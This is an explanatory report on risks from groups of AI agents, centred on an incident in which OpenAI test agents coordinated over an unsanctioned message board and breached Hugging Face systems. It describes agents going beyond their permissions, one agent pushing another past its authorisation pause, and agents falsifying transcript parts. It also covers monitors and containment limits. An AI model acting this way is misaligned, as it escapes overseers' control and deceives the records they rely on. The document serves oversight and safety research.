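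In the Hugging Face incident, the agents may have worsened each other's conduct as well as adding to each other's abilities. Some justified continuing by pointing out that their peers were doing the same. According to the review, however, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been easy to persuade. Some agents refused. One wrote that it was looking at infrastructure hacking and should not take part.

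The review also warns that many agents could go wrong at the same time if they share a model and encounter the same material. It recommends using a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family, which fits the evidence on shared errors.

The review is more speculative when it argues that rogue swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than individual agents. An agent with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit others, so such goals might spread. But the Hugging Face agents kept to the modest goal of passing their test, and the review calls the evidence mixed.

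OpenAI traces part of the problem to training. It trains agents to work together through an official tool, and it believes some of them learned to look for other channels when the tool was missing. In one training run behind the main model, serious cases of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data, became much more common as training went on. Training that makes useful teams more productive may therefore also make agents more likely to form teams no one asked for.

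### How few tests measure groups

Company safety reports hardly cover any of this. In August 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in the system cards that developers publish with new models. These were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and a set of basic tests in the Claude Opus 5 card.

For those tests, Anthropic ran teams of 5 and 10 equal agents, and a design in which a lead agent could create any number of subagents. In a search for obscure facts on the web, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points above the best single agent. The team of five was 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a limit of 10 million tokens, and the team of ten was 5.9 times as fast. In a test of rebuilding computer programs, a team of five reached a given score 2.2 times as fast as a single agent.

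Five agents were 5.6 times as fast as one. This may look superlinear, but each team member had a limit of 1 million tokens, so the single agent could work for much longer. Doubling the team to ten raised the speed by only about 5%.

These tests measured score, speed and cost, but not whether a team of ten was better than a single agent at anything dangerous or more likely to break rules.

### A group-level evaluation

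A developer could turn the test for superlinear scaling into a safety evaluation by also varying the communication structure and the budget, and recording how the agents behave as well as what they produce.

For example, a developer could test teams of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 agents that work under a coordinator, share a message board or have no contact. The developer would run each team with a fixed allowance per agent and again with a fixed total budget. Ten runs of each combination of team size and structure with a fixed allowance per agent would be equivalent to about 4,300 single-agent runs. Teams of 100 would account for about 70% of that.

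To measure conduct, the developer would record whether agents:

- used communication channels that no one had given them;
- went beyond their permissions;
- interfered with other agents' work;
- stopped or reported a problem when they saw one.

Tests should include some impossible tasks. The cybersecurity test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A test with only solvable tasks might have missed the behaviour.

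A test that finds no serious breach is weaker evidence about a group of agents than it looks. Because agents influence each other, a run with 100 agents is only one observation of how a group behaves. If ten runs all end without a serious breach, such breaches could still occur in as many as 26% of runs, using a 95% confidence limit. After 100 runs without one, the limit is about 3%.

Forecasts of output for larger groups are also uncertain. Suppose teams of 3, 10 and 30 agents find about 30, 100 and 300 software flaws, and results typically vary by 20% between runs. A few such runs could fit a sublinear, linear or superlinear trend.

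| Trend | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Forecast for 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.85 | 36 | 100 | 254 | 5,000 |
| β = 1.00 | 30 | 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| β = 1.15 | 25 | 100 | 354 | 20,000 |

At 30 agents, the linear and superlinear trends differ by only 18%. At 1,000 agents, they differ by a factor of two. If the estimate of β is wrong by Δ, the forecast for N agents is wrong by a factor of

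(N/10)^Δ

An error of 0.15 in the exponent β makes the forecast wrong by a factor of 1.4 for 90 agents, 2.0 for 1,000 and 2.8 for 10,000. A developer should therefore publish the range of forecasts along with the best estimate. Even that range assumes that β stays constant, although the curves for agent teams often start steeply and then flatten.

This is a reason to expand in steps. A developer that triples the team each time, and checks both output and conduct before going further, needs four steps to get from 30 agents to 1,000. It never relies on a forecast for a team more than three times as large as any it has tested.

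### Proposals for overseeing groups

Researchers called for tests like these well before the Hugging Face incident. Hammond, Chan and colleagues warned in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. They proposed testing whether groups of AI systems can manipulate people, collude or override safeguards, and studying how well simulations match real use. Their suggestions for governments include new kinds of documentation, restrictions on some development and deployment, and liability rules.

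*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, 2025) argues that general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents that have complementary skills but are not generally intelligent individually. It proposes controlling the environment in which agents meet, using closed or partly closed economies where market rules govern what agents exchange, supported by audits, reputation scores and human oversight. These controls would keep working after a model's release, when agents may combine in ways that no one tested. But they work only if agents stay inside the controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents got out of theirs.

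Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, are more concerned with who is able to act. Australia's industry department published their report in August 2026, but it is not government policy and makes no policy recommendations. It distinguishes three settings:

- One organisation controls all the agents and can stop any of them.
- Several organisations run agents in a shared environment under agreed rules, and each can stop only its own.
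- Agents meet on the open internet, where no one is in charge.

The Hugging Face incident started in the first setting and spread to the third. OpenAI could stop its agents, but Hugging Face had to defend its systems against agents it did not control.

The three proposals are largely compatible. The pre-release tests that Hammond and colleagues suggest can show what a group of agents might do. Controlled environments limit what it can do in practice, and the Australian framework shows who would have to run them. None of the proposals gives a tested number of agents at which stricter rules should begin.

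### Responsibility and records

Reid and colleagues argue that an identifiable person or organisation should be answerable for each agent. Agents may exist only briefly, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit doesn't deter them, so responsibility has to rest with people.

It can be hard to tell which agent caused a harm, even when one company owns them all. During the Hugging Face incident, an agent paused because it recognised that it was not authorised to run code on the company's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a deadline, and the first carried on. OpenAI was responsible for both. If two companies had owned them, each could have blamed the other, and a court would have needed to know who sent which message and what the recipient already knew.

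Overseeing interacting agents requires a common record of their messages and actions. Companies could share this record after an incident without publishing all of it. Reid and colleagues treat shared logs and agent identities as foundations for other controls. Reputation scores, for example, are useless if an agent can return under a new name.

Agents must not be able to edit the record. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both findings support keeping an independent copy out of the agents' reach.

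People also have to act on what the record shows. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using a message board. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked unusual activity to a test in which agents were using such a board, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the agents' communication was. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind any alert of the highest severity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

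### Limits on numbers and connections

A limit on team size would be hard to define. Most of the agents in the cybersecurity test officially worked alone, so a rule based on official teams would have counted each of them as a team of one. Reid and colleagues define a link between agents as any channel through which one affects another, including shared files. A limit based on that definition would count all the agents connected by such links, whatever their assignments.

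Limiting connections between agents can reduce risk without reducing the number of agents. In the earlier model with q = 1 in 1,000, an average of 632 out of 1,000 agents get a way around the restriction when they all share a single board. The average falls to 95 when the agents are divided into sealed groups of 100, and to 10 when they are divided into sealed groups of ten.

The same arithmetic applies to useful discoveries. If one agent finds a good lemma or a faster method, sealed groups keep it from agents in other groups. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it took 33 independent agents to match five that shared their progress.

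Other safeguards can leave useful communication in place. Martin describes Anthropic's run with 1,000 agents that shared a database but worked in isolated workspaces, with automatic checks before they acted and a review of their actions afterwards. Anthropic combined these safeguards because it doesn't consider any one of them sufficient to contain a team.

### How much model-level safety can do

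Another reading of the Hugging Face incident is that ordinary safeguards failed. OpenAI had turned off some protections to measure the models' full abilities, and it was not running its reasoning monitors on the test. In later experiments, giving agents the instructions and software that customers use could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

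Better models help too. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 agents with conflicting tasks nearly always reached a truce, while older models often kept fighting. An agent that refuses to join an attack is also safer in any group. At current team sizes, making each agent safer probably does more than any rule designed for groups, and it also protects people who use only one agent.

But growth in the number of agents can cancel that benefit. Suppose better safeguards cut q, each agent's chance of finding a way around a restriction, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. The chance that at least one of 1,000 agents finds one falls from 63% to 1%. With 100,000 agents, it is back at 63%. Safer models also don't stop attackers from splitting a harmful job into pieces that each look acceptable.

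Stricter oversight has drawbacks. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August, and the company reported substantial engineering work and significant delays to its research. Rules for large groups of agents would also affect defenders, who can use swarms to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them. The rules would currently have little effect on most other companies, since Reid and colleagues found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents into larger systems.

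A fixed cap on the number of agents would treat harmless and dangerous teams alike. Twenty agents with passwords and internet access may need closer supervision than a thousand that can only write and check proofs. Regulators could instead require tests of the whole team when its size, connections and access to outside systems together exceed what the developer has already tested. Under this rule, Anthropic's Fermat team could exchange ideas freely because its agents had no internet access.
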